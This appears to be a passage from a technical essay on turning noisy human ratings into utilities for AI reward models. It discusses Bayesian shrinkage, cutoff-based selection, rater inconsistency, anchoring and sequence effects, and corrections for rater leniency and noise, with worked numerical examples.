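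Choosing the output most likely to exceed a cutoff can mean giving up one with higher expected utility. Suppose a third output, C, has 99 ratings that average 7.92. Its posterior has a mean of 7.9 and a standard deviation of 0.1, so C has a 16% chance of being worth more than 8. A has a 24% chance, so a developer using a cutoff of 8 would choose A, although C's expected utility is 0.4 points higher. *Optimizing Fixed Targets in Organizations Through Simulation* (Hupman and Abbas, 2014) studies the same kind of loss, which it calls a value gap, in company divisions that maximise their chance of meeting a target.

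Whether the loss matters depends on what the developer needs. If an answer worth 7.9 is as useless as one worth 3, A is the better bet. Animals may also have needs with a cutoff like this. *Irrational risk aversion in an ant* describes experiments in which small birds called yellow-eyed juncos chose between a feeder with a fixed number of seeds and one with a variable number but the same average. Birds with plenty of energy preferred the fixed feeder, and birds short of energy preferred the variable one. In later theory, the preference disappears when energy is very high or very low, much as A and B have nearly the same chance of exceeding a cutoff of 4.

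For most outputs, though, an answer just below the cutoff is nearly as useful as one just above it. Bordley and LiCalzi (2000), in *Decision analysis using targets instead of utility functions*, offer a way to soften the cutoff by making it uncertain. They prove that, under standard axioms of rational choice, maximising expected utility in the economists' stricter sense is equivalent to maximising the chance of meeting an uncertain target. If the target is equally likely to be anywhere on the scale, the best choice is the output with the highest posterior mean. If the target is more likely to be near a midpoint and equally likely to fall on either side, it is best to avoid risk above the midpoint and seek it below. A fixed cutoff is the extreme case, where the target is certain to be at a single point.

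Rating noise softens the cutoff in the same way. Suppose the developer wants the output that is more likely to get a rating above 8 from the next rater. The next rating varies with both the uncertainty about u and the rater's noise, so its variance is 0.5 + 1 = 1.5 for A and 0.2 + 1 = 1.2 for B. A has a 34% chance of a rating above 8 and B has a 36% chance, although A is more likely to be truly worth more than 8. *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* uses one noise term for both the rater's error and uncertainty about the cutoff's location, so its model of a thumbs-up is also a soft cutoff.

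The cutoff also has to match the decision. *Invidious Comparisons* (Gu and Koenker, 2020) gives an example in which 85% of items are worth −1, 10% are worth 0.5 and 5% are worth 5, and some measurements are much noisier than others. The aim is to find the best 5%. Ranking items by their chance of being worth more than 0 finds 39% of them, while ranking by their chance of being in the top 5% finds 69%, under the same limits on the length of the list and the share of wrong selections. The first ranking uses up places on the list on items that are almost certainly worth only a little more than 0.

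Henderson and Newton therefore let the cutoff depend on the length of the list, which maximises the expected overlap between the chosen list and the true one. In the A and B example, the top 10% of outputs are worth more than 7.3, and B is more likely than A to be among them (76% against 62%). The top 1% are worth more than 8.3, and A is more likely to be among those (12% against 5%).

### When the methods agree

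These disagreements between averages, posterior means and the chance of exceeding a cutoff come from the unequal numbers of ratings. Suppose A gets three more ratings and its average becomes 8.5. Both outputs now have four ratings, so shrinkage moves each average one-fifth of the way towards 6. The posterior means are 8.0 and 7.6, both with variance 0.2. A now has the higher average, the higher posterior mean and the better chance of exceeding any cutoff.

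Gu and Koenker prove that this holds generally for measurements with equal bell-curve noise and a common prior, even if the prior is not a bell curve. A developer who collects the same number of ratings for every output, from equally reliable raters, can therefore rank the outputs by their plain averages and lose nothing. The averages will still be too spread out, which matters if the developer wants to know how good the outputs are as well as their order.

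The result does not apply when ratings are converted to likes and counted. If A's four ratings are 10, 10, 7 and 7, and B's are all 8, A has the higher average. But if a rating of 8 or more counts as a like, A has two likes and B has four.

Methods can also agree with each other and still be inaccurate. Gu and Koenker consider selecting the top 10% of items when, as here, the noise in each measurement has the same variance as the true values. Even if the developer knows the prior exactly, slightly more than half of the selected items are not in the true top 10%. Half of these wrong selections fall below the threshold by more than about half a point on the scale used here. With four ratings per item instead of one, about a third of the selections would be wrong. At this level of noise, collecting more ratings can matter more than the choice of method.

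### Two separate choices

The names "regression", "Bayesian" and "sorting" combine two choices that a developer can make separately. The first is whether to treat a rating as a number, an ordered category, or a yes or no. The second is whether to keep a single estimate for each output or a posterior distribution after fitting.

| A rating is | Keep one estimate | Keep a posterior |
|---|---|---|
| A number | Regression | Bell-curve posterior or Gaussian process |
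| An ordered category | Ordinal model, best fit only | Ordinal model with a prior |
| Yes or no | Classifier | Thumbs-up model with a prior |

*Bayesian Deck-of-cards-based Ordinal Regression with Sequential Preference Elicitation* (2026) fits the same kind of data both ways. People rank options and place blank cards between them to show how far apart they are. One version of the method keeps a posterior, and the other keeps a single estimate that it updates after each session. Simulated tests included data with up to 50% inconsistency. Both versions are fast enough at the size tested. Updating the posterior once took 1.0 to 1.6 seconds on one processor core, and the single-estimate version processed a sequence of ten sessions in about 0.4 seconds.

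Ridge regression estimates A at 7.5 and B at 7.6, the same as the posterior means. The posterior is needed only to calculate the 45% chance that A is better than B and the probabilities of exceeding 7 or 8.

Once the developer has a posterior, they can also choose an attitude to risk. In *Bayesian Average Ratings* (2012), Miller uses the posterior for an item's share of likes and supposes that ranking an item too high is five times as bad as ranking it too low. The best score is then the value with a one-in-six posterior chance that the share is below it. If ratings of 8 or more count as likes, A scores 0.41 and B scores 0.48, which breaks the earlier tie in favour of B. Unlike a fixed cutoff on true utility, this rule penalises uncertainty whether an output's estimate is high or low.

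Which combination to use depends on four factual questions:

1. Are inconsistent ratings errors about a fixed preference? The calculation for B treats its 7 and its 9 as two readings of the same utility, which would be wrong if they reflect a real change of mind.
2. Do different raters mean the same thing by a score? If A's only rater is a point more generous than most, A's posterior mean should be 7.0 instead of 7.5.
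3. How much information does a cutoff discard? With a cutoff of 7, B's lowest rating counts as much as A's 9.
4. What happens when a system optimises the estimate? Overrating A costs little when the alternative is B, but a system that searches thousands of outputs for the highest score is likely to find those that the estimate overrates most.

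## Are inconsistent ratings errors about a fixed preference?

Someone who gives output B a 7 in one session and a 9 in another may have a fixed opinion and report it with some error. They may instead have changed their mind, or had no settled opinion and formed a new one each time. Asking people to rate the same outputs again helps separate these possibilities.

### Rating the same thing twice

*I like it... I like it not* (Amatriain, Pujol and Oliver, 2009) reports a study in which people rated the same films in separate sessions. The root mean square difference between sessions ranged from 0.557 to 0.8156 stars on a five-star scale. If each rating has independent noise with standard deviation s, the difference between two ratings has variance 2s². This puts s between 0.557/√2 = 0.39 and 0.8156/√2 = 0.58 stars, so a single rating is typically off by about half a star.

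The two errors are probably not independent, because people may remember their first rating and repeat it, mistakes included. If the errors have a correlation of 0.3, the difference between the ratings has a variance of only 2s² × 0.7, and the same data imply an s of 0.47 to 0.69.

In *The Magic Barrier Revisited*, Jasberg and Sizov (2017) had 67 people watch film and television trailers and rate them in five rounds. To try to limit the effect of memory, they recorded the ratings of five trailers and used five others as distractions. In about 35% of cases, the person gave a trailer the same rating every time. In about half they used two different ratings, and in the remaining 15% three or more. Nearly nine in ten people changed their rating of one trailer at least once, but only about half did so for another. Most of the changes were small. *Assessment of Prediction Techniques* (2017), which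 also had people rate trailers several times, found constant ratings in only 27% of cases.

Five identical answers are a demanding test, so these results are weaker evidence against a fixed preference than they look. Someone whose opinion is exactly 3.5 would give a mixture of 3s and 4s even with very little noise. Correlations are more informative, and they can be fairly high. For *Ambiguous Images With Human Judgments for Robust Visual Event Classification* (2022), five annotators scored 60 images each for a second time, and their new scores had an average correlation of 0.788 with their old ones. The correlation between two different annotators' scores was only 0.673. So the annotators had views of their own that lasted from one session to the next, even about images chosen for being ambiguous. *Consistency is Key* (Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues, 2025) proposes using people's agreement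 with themselves in this way to work out why labels vary.

Two sessions can't distinguish noise from a change of mind, since either one lowers the correlation. A third session can. Suppose ratings have a reliability of 0.8, and people's true opinions in one session have a correlation of 0.9 with their opinions in the next. Ratings from neighbouring sessions then have a correlation of 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, and those from the first and third have a correlation of 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.648. Multiplying the two neighbouring correlations and dividing by the third gives

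0.72 × 0.72 / 0.648 = 0.8,

which is the reliability, with the change of opinion removed. If opinions had not changed at all, all three correlations would have been 0.8. The method assumes that the noise is independent between sessions and that opinions change step by step, so that the first opinion affects the third only through the second. It also counts anything that lasts for several sessions as part of the opinion, including a bad month at work.

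### The magic barrier

Even a perfect regression predicts ratings with an expected squared error of s², the noise variance. People who work on recommender systems call the square root of this minimum the *magic barrier*.

In *Estimating the Magic Barrier of Recommender Systems*, Said, Jain and colleagues (2012) showed that the magic barrier can be estimated by asking people to rate things again. They used Moviepilot, a commercial film site with a scale from 0 to 10 in half-point steps. In the spring of 2011, 306 users gave 6,299 new ratings of 2,329 films, which the team compared with the users' existing ratings. Some users' tastes had presumably changed since they first rated the films, and this method counts such changes as noise.

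Jasberg and Sizov put the barrier for their trailers at about 0.73 stars, but they calculated it from only the 213 combinations of person and trailer in which the rating varied. Including the other 122, with a variance of zero, reduces the barrier to about 0.58. They also made a smaller error in the opposite direction by dividing each sum of squared deviations by five, the number of ratings, when dividing by four gives an unbiased estimate of the variance. Correcting both errors gives about 0.65, a little above the range that the film sessions imply if errors are independent.

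They then applied their results to the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict film ratings. The winning system had a root mean square error of 0.8567, and they estimated the barrier at 0.6687, which would leave room for an improvement of about 20%. This estimate makes the big assumption that people are as inconsistent in rating films on Netflix as they were in rating trailers in an experiment. The film sessions also suggest there was room for improvement, since noise of 0.39 to 0.58 stars would account for only 21% to 45% of the winner's squared error.

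Noise also makes good systems hard to rank. Jasberg and Sizov compared three sets of predictions, one of which was each person's own average rating. No predictions can do better than those averages in the long run, but in some rounds of ratings another set had a lower error. A developer who picks the reward model with the lowest error on a small test set could easily be picking one that did best by chance.

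The barrier limits how well a system can predict *ratings*. If all the ratings of confident answers are half a point too high, a system that predicts the inflated ratings perfectly will reach the barrier, but its utilities for those answers will be wrong by half a point. A retest doesn't reveal this error or leniency.

### Errors that follow a pattern

Some inconsistency has identifiable causes, such as the item the person rated just before. Psychologists have long known that people judge by comparison with recent experience. In a 1968 experiment by Allen Parducci, people rated poisoning a neighbour's barking dog as more evil after judging the theft of a hotel towel than after judging the use of guns on striking workers.

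Vinson, Dale and Jones (2019), in *Decision contamination in the wild*, looked for the same effect in over 2 million Yelp reviews and over 4 million Amazon reviews of films and television. They measured how far each rating was from the average of the reviewer's other ratings. On Yelp, a rating was about 0.16 stars lower for each extra star in the previous review, and the effect shrank to about 0.03 stars for a review seven places back. The effect explained at most 2% or 3% of the variance, and the Amazon results were similar.

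Even this may be too high, because the average that they subtracted includes the previous rating. A generous previous rating raises the average and so makes the next rating look low. For a reviewer with four other ratings, one extra star raises the average by a quarter of a star. Vinson and colleagues found no effect when they shuffled the reviews, but this rules out the problem only if the shuffled rating was also part of the average. The laboratory evidence is better because the experimenter controls what comes first.

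The previous item can cause noise or bias, depending on how the developer orders the answers. If each rater sees them in a different random order, a given answer sometimes follows a better one and sometimes a worse one, and the effect averages out. If every rater sees the same order, an answer that follows a terrible one gets the same advantage each time, and adding raters won't remove it.

Researchers can also estimate the effect and subtract it. Mozer, Pashler and colleagues inferred the impression behind each rating from the whole series of ratings, which reduced the error in people's judgements by over 20% (*Improving Human Judgments by Decontaminating Sequential Dependencies*, 2010). The task was to estimate lengths, so they could check the results against the true lengths. Mozer, Link and Pashler later developed a method that can be trained without the right answers (*An Unsupervised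 Decontamination Procedure for Improving the Reliability of Human Judgments*, 2011). This matters for utilities because nobody knows their true values.

Ratings also move towards any number that people see first. In *Is seeing believing?*, Cosley and colleagues (2003) found that users of a recommender system tended to rate towards the prediction on the screen, whether or not it was accurate. (They also found that people rated fairly consistently across different rating scales, which is some evidence that they had an opinion to report.) *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?* describes three laboratory experiments on the same effect. In the first two, people rated television programmes immediately after watching them and the system's rating still influenced theirs, so the effect is not limited to people who remember poorly what they are rating.

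If a displayed prediction p has a weight of 0.3, the average rating is 0.7u + 0.3p, where u is what the answer is worth to the raters. When an answer is worth 3 and the system predicts 4, raters give it 3.3 on average, so the prediction appears to be 0.7 too high when it is really 1 too high. Collecting more ratings only estimates the 3.3 more precisely, and raters would look consistent in a retest with the same prediction on the screen. Retraining on only the new ratings helps, because the next prediction is 3.3 and the next average is 3.09, but it is simpler to hide the prediction until the person has answered.

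A third pattern comes from people who are training a learner. TAMER's regression assumes that feedback depends only on the state and the action. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, showed that this is false. Whether people gave positive or negative feedback for a decision also depended on how the learner was currently behaving. The team's method, COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), therefore treats feedback as an estimate of

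value of the action − average value of what the learner does now.

Suppose an action is worth 6. It gets feedback of +3 while the learner's usual behaviour is worth 3, and −1 once the usual behaviour is worth 7. The trainer's opinion of the action has not changed, and neither response is a mistake. A regression that stores both labels would predict their average, +1, but that average would depend on when most of the feedback arrived, and more feedback doesn't solve the problem. COACH instead uses each piece of feedback as it arrives to make the action more or less likely, and the feedback approaches zero as the learner runs out of ways to improve.

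This could affect ratings of chatbots too. If people rate an answer relative to what they have come to expect, a 4 from two years ago does not mean the same thing as a 4 from today, and a developer who pools the two is mixing different scales.

### Answers made up on the spot

All these explanations still assume that people have a fixed utility, but describe a more complicated process for turning it into a rating. Ghafouri and colleagues instead argue that for some questions people have no opinion until somebody asks, and then construct one from whatever is on their mind.

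In preference reversals, people choose A over B but give B the higher number when they rate each on its own. A single utility function can't produce both answers unless the two question formats have different biases. People also choose differently between treatments when told the survival rate is 90% than when told the mortality rate is 10%. Even if we call the difference an error, it is hard to say which answer is wrong.

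Ghafouri and colleagues looked for similar instability in two datasets with 100-point ratings, PRISM (ratings of chatbots' responses) and PluriHarms (ratings of how harmful prompts are). They found pairs of very similar items rated by the same annotator, and called a pair inconsistent if the two ratings differed by 15 points or more. By this measure, 20% of 683 pairs in PRISM and 36% of 673 pairs in PluriHarms were inconsistent. They also report that the median PRISM annotator was inconsistent on 56% of pairs. This is compatible with the 20% only if annotators with many pairs were much more consistent than the rest, or if the median leaves out some annotators.

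The overall rates are less alarming than they may seem, because people seem to be about as consistent about chatbots and harmful prompts as they are about films, and most of us would say that people have opinions about films. A five-star scale spans 4 stars, so the differences between film sessions, 0.557 to 0.8156 stars, equal about 14 to 20 points on a 100-point scale. If such differences follow a bell curve, gaps of 15 points or more should occur 28% to 46% of the time.

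The large gaps are harder to explain this way. For prompts in PluriHarms with the same meaning but different wording, 16.7% of the gaps were over 30 points, while noise like that in the film ratings would produce 3% to 14%. Some gaps are far larger than such noise would produce. One annotator rated a chatbot's reply to "Hello", which was a greeting and an offer of help, at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another rated two requests for help disabling a reactor's safety systems, giving one the maximum rating for harm and the other 0.

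Carelessness may account for some inconsistent ratings. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that inconsistency persists among annotators who pass attention checks, and that it varies with the content. They took 44 cases from PRISM in which an annotator had rated identical responses to the same prompt at least 15 points apart, and sorted them by most likely cause. In 25 cases, mostly routine material such as greetings, they judged that the annotator had no real preference. In 14, the annotator seemed to have constructed one, and the other five were mainly misunderstandings of the task. These proportions don't show how common each problem is in ratings generally, because the team chose only inconsistent cases. The team also had to infer the causes, since no annotator explained their thinking.

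In one example of constructed preferences, an annotator rated a chatbot's neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 once and 54 another time. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that the answer can seem balanced or evasive, depending on which thought comes to mind. If the two thoughts are equally likely, the annotator's average rating is 70.5. If a slightly different rating form brings the thought of balance to mind 80% of the time, the average is 80.4. Both averages are accurate, and neither is a better measure of what the annotator really thinks.

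Jasberg and Sizov's *Probabilistic Perspectives on Collecting Human Uncertainty in Predictive Data Mining* (2017) seems to offer further evidence that people hold a range of opinions rather than a single one. They asked people how confident they were in each possible rating of a trailer, from 1 to 5 stars, and weighted the ratings by their answers. The resulting spread averaged about 1.3 stars, much more than the variation in the same people's repeated ratings. They conclude that a single star rating leaves out most of what people have in mind.

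But the lowest confidence on their form was 1, not 0. Somebody who is certain that a trailer deserves 4 stars gives that rating a confidence of 5 and each of the others a 1, and the formula still gives a spread of 1.2 stars. For somebody with no idea, who gives all five ratings equal confidence, the spread is 1.4. A result of 1.3 is therefore weak evidence of how uncertain people felt.

### Predicting unstable judgements

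Even if the critics are right about the Kanye West answer, it would still be useful to know that this annotator rates it around 70 and some rude answer around 20. Thurstone's model required only that reactions vary around a stable centre, and u can be that centre. Ghafouri and colleagues accept much of this. They say that an annotator who prefers A to B in 75% of contexts has a weak preference that can be measured, and that training on it can be defensible.

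Averaging can also recover a good deal from poor answers. If single answers have a reliability of just 0.3, the mean of 20 independent answers has a reliability of

20 × 0.3 / (1 + 19 × 0.3) = 0.90.

So individual answers can be unstable while their average is stable. The meaning of that average depends on the contexts in which people gave the ratings. If people will use a chatbot in roughly the same frame of mind as the annotators who rated it, the average is a reasonable forecast of how much they will like it. If the rating form made annotators think about balance, but users mostly notice evasion, the forecast will be too high, and collecting more ratings on the same form will not correct this.

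When an annotator has no preference, their average rating predicts nothing. The three ratings of the greeting have a mean of 53. With three hundred more, the developer would know the mean to within a few points, but it would describe how this annotator fills in a form when they don't care about the answer. This does little harm if the noise is the same for every greeting. It does more harm if the ratings follow an irrelevant feature, such as wording, because a reward model can learn that pattern.

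I find this a better place to draw the line than the question of whether preferences are "real".

A developer can check whether the average rating from one set of sessions predicts the same people's ratings or choices in another setting. If it does, the average is useful whether or not the annotators had a fixed preference.

### Random errors and regular ones

Neural networks can learn from labels that are mostly wrong. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) trained networks to recognise handwritten digits, adding 100 randomly labelled examples for every correctly labelled one. The networks still classified over 90% of new digits correctly.

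A random label is right one time in ten, so out of every 101 labels, 100 of them random, about 11 are correct and each of the nine wrong digits gets about 10. The correct label is still the most common by about one percentage point. A network can detect that difference with enough examples, and it needs more of them as the noise increases.

Random ratings behave much the same way. If a quarter of the ratings on a 1-to-5 scale are random, an answer that deserves a 5 will average 4.5, and one that deserves a 1 will average 1.5. The averages move towards the middle of the scale but stay in the same order, which fits the earlier finding that replacing a quarter of the labels at random did not visibly harm an ordinal reward model.

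Now suppose that the wrong labels for the digit 1 are a little less random, and 12% of them say 7. That is more than the 11% that are correct, so a network that learns its data well will call 1s 7s. Eliezer Yudkowsky makes this kind of argument about human feedback in *AGI Ruin* (2022). Raters' errors, he writes, are regular and predictable, so a system that learns faithfully from their feedback learns the errors along with the preferences. (He expects disaster when a powerful system then maximises the result, which is a separate step in the argument.)

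The two claims are compatible because Rolnick and colleagues' result depends on errors having no pattern, while Yudkowsky's argument is about errors that have one. Optimists and pessimists disagree about how much of the error in real ratings has a pattern. The retest studies can't settle this because they measure only the error that changes between sessions.

With noise of s = 0.5 stars per rating, a shared bias of 0.1 stars adds more error to an average than the noise does once there are more than 25 ratings. A reward model combines evidence from thousands of similar answers, so for a feature as common as a confident tone, the error from shared bias can easily be larger than the error from noise.

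Ghafouri and colleagues found a sign of systematic error in PluriHarms. The less consistent half of the annotators rated prompts 13 points less harmful on average than the more consistent half did, and removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts. If inconsistency were only noise around a shared opinion, the two halves should have had similar averages. Part of the difference may come from the scale's upper limit, though, since someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. The team also leaves open whether removing the most inconsistent annotators would produce a better reward model.

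A defender of the standard approach can answer that a richer model of the rater would account for such patterns. Ghafouri and colleagues agree that the tools exist, but object that extra parameters can't turn an answer with no opinion behind it into information. That objection holds for the greeting, but it is less persuasive for errors that follow a pattern, because if an error is regular enough for a network to learn, a developer who notices it can model it too. The effects of the previous item and the displayed prediction are easy to model, since the developer decides what raters see and can vary it. A taste for confident answers is harder to model. Having people rate the same content in a confident and a hesitant version would measure how much the tone adds to the score, but not how much of that is error.

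## Do different raters mean the same thing by a score?

Two raters can each be perfectly consistent and still never give the same score to the same answer. Suppose three explanations of mortgages, X, Y and Z, are worth 5, 6 and 7. A strict rater gives them 3, 4 and 5, and a lenient rater gives them 7, 8 and 9. They agree on the order, but the strict rater's highest score is below the lenient rater's lowest.

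If both rate all three, the averages are 5, 6 and 7, and a regression on the scores ranks the explanations correctly. But raters on a large project usually see different outputs. If the strict rater sees only Z and gives it a 5, and the lenient rater sees only X and gives it a 7, the regression ranks the worst explanation above the best. Applying the same cutoff to both raters can fail even when they both see everything. If 6 or more counts as liked, the strict rater likes none of the three and the lenient rater likes them all, so each explanation gets one like and one dislike.

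When a developer assigns outputs to raters at random, differences in leniency between raters act as extra noise. If utilities have a variance of 4 and rating noise has a variance of 2, leniency with a variance of 1 lowers the reliability of a single rating from 0.67 to 0.57. When assignments follow a pattern, leniency causes bias instead. If the lenient raters score most of the Spanish answers, a reward model can learn to favor answers in Spanish.

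Leniency seems to be a smaller problem than noise in some settings, but not a negligible one. *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews* (2023) cites estimates for papers submitted to NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, in 2014. The variance of reviewers' leniency was 0.19 times the variance of the papers' quality, and the variance of the remaining noise was 1.01 times, so leniency accounted for about 9% of the variation in scores and noise for 46%. When people rated reviews instead of papers, the ratio for leniency was about 0.45 for most kinds of evaluator and 0.78 for authors. Language models used as raters also differ from people in strictness. In *Rating the Raters* (2026), every model tested flagged hate speech more readily than the median human rater did.

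### Correcting for leniency and scale

The simplest correction is to subtract each rater's mean. The strict rater's scores become −1, 0 and 1, and so do the lenient rater's. This correction assumes that every rater saw equally good answers on average. Suppose two raters use the scale identically, but one gets answers worth 8, 9 and 10 and the other gets answers worth 3, 4 and 5. Subtracting the means turns both sets into −1, 0 and 1. The answer worth 5 now scores higher than the one worth 8.

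Some raters also use a narrower range than others, giving 6, 7 and 8 to answers that a colleague scores 4, 7 and 10. Subtracting each rater's mean and then dividing by their spread makes the two sets match. The division adds the assumption that the answers each rater scored varied equally in quality. If one rater's answers were all about equally good, dividing makes the small differences between them look as large as the differences other raters saw.

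A better method is to estimate leniency and utility together. The model is

r = u + b_j + error,

where b_j is the leniency of rater j. The raters then need some outputs in common. Suppose the strict rater gives X a 3 and Y a 4, and the lenient rater gives Y an 8 and Z a 9. Their scores for Y show that the lenient rater gives 4 points more, so Z would get a 5 from the strict rater and belongs at the top. With noise of variance 2, one shared answer is not enough, because noise alone gives the difference between two scores a standard deviation of 2 points. With 16 shared answers, the average difference has a standard deviation of 0.5. Two raters don't have to share outputs directly if other raters link them.

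Without shared outputs, the developer can still compare a rater's average with the overall average, provided that the assignment was random. But this difference is itself noisy, so it needs shrinkage. In the example above, leniency has a variance of 1, and one person's ratings have a variance of 6 (4 from utility and 2 from noise). If a developer estimates a rater's leniency from earlier ratings and uses it to correct the next one, the variance of the leniency error that remains is:

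| Earlier ratings | No correction | Subtract the full difference | Subtract a shrunken difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 0.67 |
| 6 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 24 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.20 |

The last column multiplies the difference by n/(n + 6), where n is the number of earlier ratings. With fewer than six earlier ratings, subtracting the full difference is worse than subtracting nothing. This may help explain why John Langford, a programme chair of the machine-learning conference ICML in 2012, generally found normalising reviewers' scores "significantly harmful" when he tried it. *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9* (Wang and Shah, 2018) quotes him.

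*PEBS* applies shrinkage to reward models. It fits a line for each rater,

score = slope × reward model's prediction + offset,

and pulls each slope and offset towards the average for all raters, more strongly when the rater has given few scores. Because the offset is relative to the predictions for the answers that the person actually saw, a rater who saw better answers does not look lenient, as long as the reward model recognises that they were better. For 1,394 raters in the PRISM dataset, with its 100-point scale, the typical error on held-back ratings was 25.5 points with one line for everybody, 23.7 with a separate line for each rater and 23.3 with shrinkage. Demographic data would not have been a good substitute for knowing who the rater was. Of the six characteristics tested, only gender had a detectable link with the offsets, and it explained 1.8% of their variation.

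The correction did not improve predictions of which of two answers a rater prefers. Accuracy was 68.3% with or without it, because a linear correction with a positive slope does not change the order of a rater's scores. Correcting for leniency therefore matters mainly when a developer combines scores from different people or needs to know how good an answer is.

### Personal cutoffs

An ordinal model can include leniency by moving all of a rater's cutoffs up or down together. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) fits a model of this kind to ratings of summaries. Leaving out a term for the quality being rated, it is

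log(P(rating = k + 1) / P(rating = k)) = quality − severity − threshold_k.

If a summary's quality is 1 above the threshold between two adjacent scores, a rater with a severity of 0 is 2.7 times as likely to give the higher score as the lower, while a rater with a severity of 1 is equally likely to give either. The model assumes that all raters space their cutoffs the same way, so it would not fit a group in which only one person keeps 10 for something exceptional. Estimating each rater's cutoffs separately would take nine numbers per rater on a 10-point scale.

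With a thumbs-up form, each rater j has only one cutoff, c_j, and the probability of a like is F((u − c_j)/s). A like is good evidence of an excellent answer if the rater's cutoff is 8, but shows little more than that the answer isn't terrible if the cutoff is 4. The developer doesn't know each rater's cutoff.

Villemaud, Sankagiri and Grossglauser (2025), in *Ranking Items from Discrete Ratings*, calculate how much harder it is to rank items without knowing each user's cutoff for liking one. In their model, item scores and user cutoffs lie between 0 and 1, and a user likes exactly the items that score above their cutoff. There is no noise, and everyone agrees on the true order. Suppose four items score 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. A user with a cutoff of 0.5 separates the top two from the bottom two, and a user with a cutoff of 0.3 then separates the bottom two from each other. A third user with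 a cutoff of 0.55 adds no information because they like the same items as the first user.

Only a user whose cutoff lies between two items can show which is better. If cutoffs are spread evenly and two items are 0.01 apart, the developer needs 100 users on average to find one. With n items scattered at random, the smallest gap is typically around 1/n², so a nearly perfect ranking takes a number of users proportional to n². (For a perfect ranking, the expected number is infinite, because the smallest gap is occasionally far smaller still.)

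Villemaud and colleagues measure the remaining uncertainty by taking the two most different orders that fit the ratings and adding up how many places each item moves between them. With n items and m users, where m is much larger than n, this total averages about 2n²/m. For 100 items it is about 20 with 1,000 users and 2 with 10,000, and a total of 2 means that one pair of neighbours is still undecided. About 660 error-free comparisons could sort the same 100 items completely. Each of the 10,000 users would have to answer at least one question, and the algorithm that Villemaud and colleagues propose needs several answers from each, because it has to locate a user's cutoff before it can make good use of that user. A developer who knew the cutoffs in advance could skip users whose cutoffs were unhelpful.

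Ratings from more users are needed when some cutoffs fall outside the range of the items. If all the items lie in the top half of the scale but cutoffs are spread over the whole of it, the remaining uncertainty is twice as large. If each user's cutoffs are spread independently, a five-point scale needs about a quarter as many users as a two-point scale, because each user has four cutoffs instead of one. A number of users proportional to n, rather than n², is enough for a rough ranking that places items within a few ranks of their true positions on average.

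The model is artificial, and Villemaud and colleagues expect noise or real disagreement to make ranking even harder. But it shows that a mix of strict and lenient raters can be useful. If all raters had the same cutoff and there were no noise, likes could only split the items into two groups, however many were collected.

### When only the order is reliable

A developer who distrusts all these corrections might keep only each rater's ranking of the outputs. This removes differences in leniency, scale and the size of the steps between scores. But it leaves no information when each rater sees only one output, which is common when a company shows two versions of a product to different people.

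Wang and Shah prove that scores can still help even if each reviewer distorts the scale arbitrarily, as long as each reviewer always gives a better item a higher score. But simply choosing the item with the higher score can be no better than tossing a coin. Suppose a strict reviewer would give a good paper 4 and a weaker one 3, while a lenient reviewer would give them 9 and 7. If each reviewer gets one of the two papers at random, the good and weaker papers are equally likely to score 4 and 7 or 9 and 3, so the good paper gets the higher score only half the time.

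However, the gap is 6 points when the higher score belongs to the better paper and 3 points when it does not. In the first case leniency adds to the difference in quality, and in the second it works against it. Wang and Shah therefore choose the paper with the higher score with probability

(1 + gap/(1 + gap)) / 2.

This probability is 92.9% for a gap of 6 and 87.5% for a gap of 3. The method is right 92.9% of the time in the first case and 12.5% in the second, or 52.7% overall. A rule of this kind provably beats a coin toss for every possible pair of distortions, and no rule without a random element can. It can also be used to improve on any method that ranks a longer list by order alone, if every true order is equally likely beforehand.

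The gain is small, and when raters use the scale in the same way, the method does worse than simply taking the higher score. If two well-calibrated reviewers give a 9 and a 7, it picks the better paper only 83% of the time, while taking the higher score would always be right. In one simulation, it made about 25% fewer errors than a coin toss when the reviewers were well calibrated, and about 9% fewer when one of them was biased. The result is a good reason to treat scores as having some value, but it doesn't give developers much reason to choose answers at random. A developer with several ratings per person would usually do better to estimate each rater's leniency.

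### Unequal noise

Raters differ in how noisy they are, as well as in how strict. If we know each rater's noise variance, we can extend the Bayesian formula by dividing each rating by its rater's variance. Suppose a careful rater with a noise variance of 1 gives an answer an 8, and a careless one with a variance of 4 gives it a 6. Ignoring the prior, the best estimate is (8/1 + 6/4) / (1/1 + 1/4) = 7.6, whereas the plain average is 7.

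The developer has to estimate those variances. The obvious method, measuring how far each person's ratings fall from everyone else's, is unfair to people who rated answers on which opinions naturally vary. *Probabilistic Modeling for Crowdsourcing Partially-Subjective Ratings* (Nguyen, Halpern and colleagues, 2016) describes a model in which both the average rating and the spread of ratings depend on the item's features. Each rater also has a probability of rating honestly. Honest ratings come from the item's own bell curve, and dishonest ones from a bell curve around the middle of the scale.

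For example, suppose a rater is honest 80% of the time, dishonest ratings have a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1, and honest ratings of an item have a mean of 4.2. If the honest ratings have a standard deviation of 0.4, a rating of 3 has only a 10% chance of being honest. If their standard deviation is 1, the chance is 66%. A lone dissenter therefore loses more credibility when nearly everyone else agrees about the item.

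Nguyen and colleagues used 24,132 ratings of short videos that showed apps running on phones with different hardware. Their model, which lets the noise vary between items, predicted the spread of ratings far better than an ordinary regression with constant noise, and the averages slightly better. To test whether it could find unreliable raters, they replaced some real ratings with false ones modelled on ratings from people they had asked to rate a video without watching it. The original version of the model identified the unreliable raters better than average distance from other people's ratings did. Letting the noise vary between items thus seems well worth the small extra effort, although they tested it on only one dataset.

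### Reliability weighting

Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, use a similar idea to train language models. They convert the ratings into comparisons and assume that each pair of responses has one true answer: the first is better, the second is better, or they tie. Each annotator has a table that gives the probability that they choose each label, given each possible true answer. The method alternates between inferring the true answers from the labels and current tables, and updating the tables from the inferred answers.

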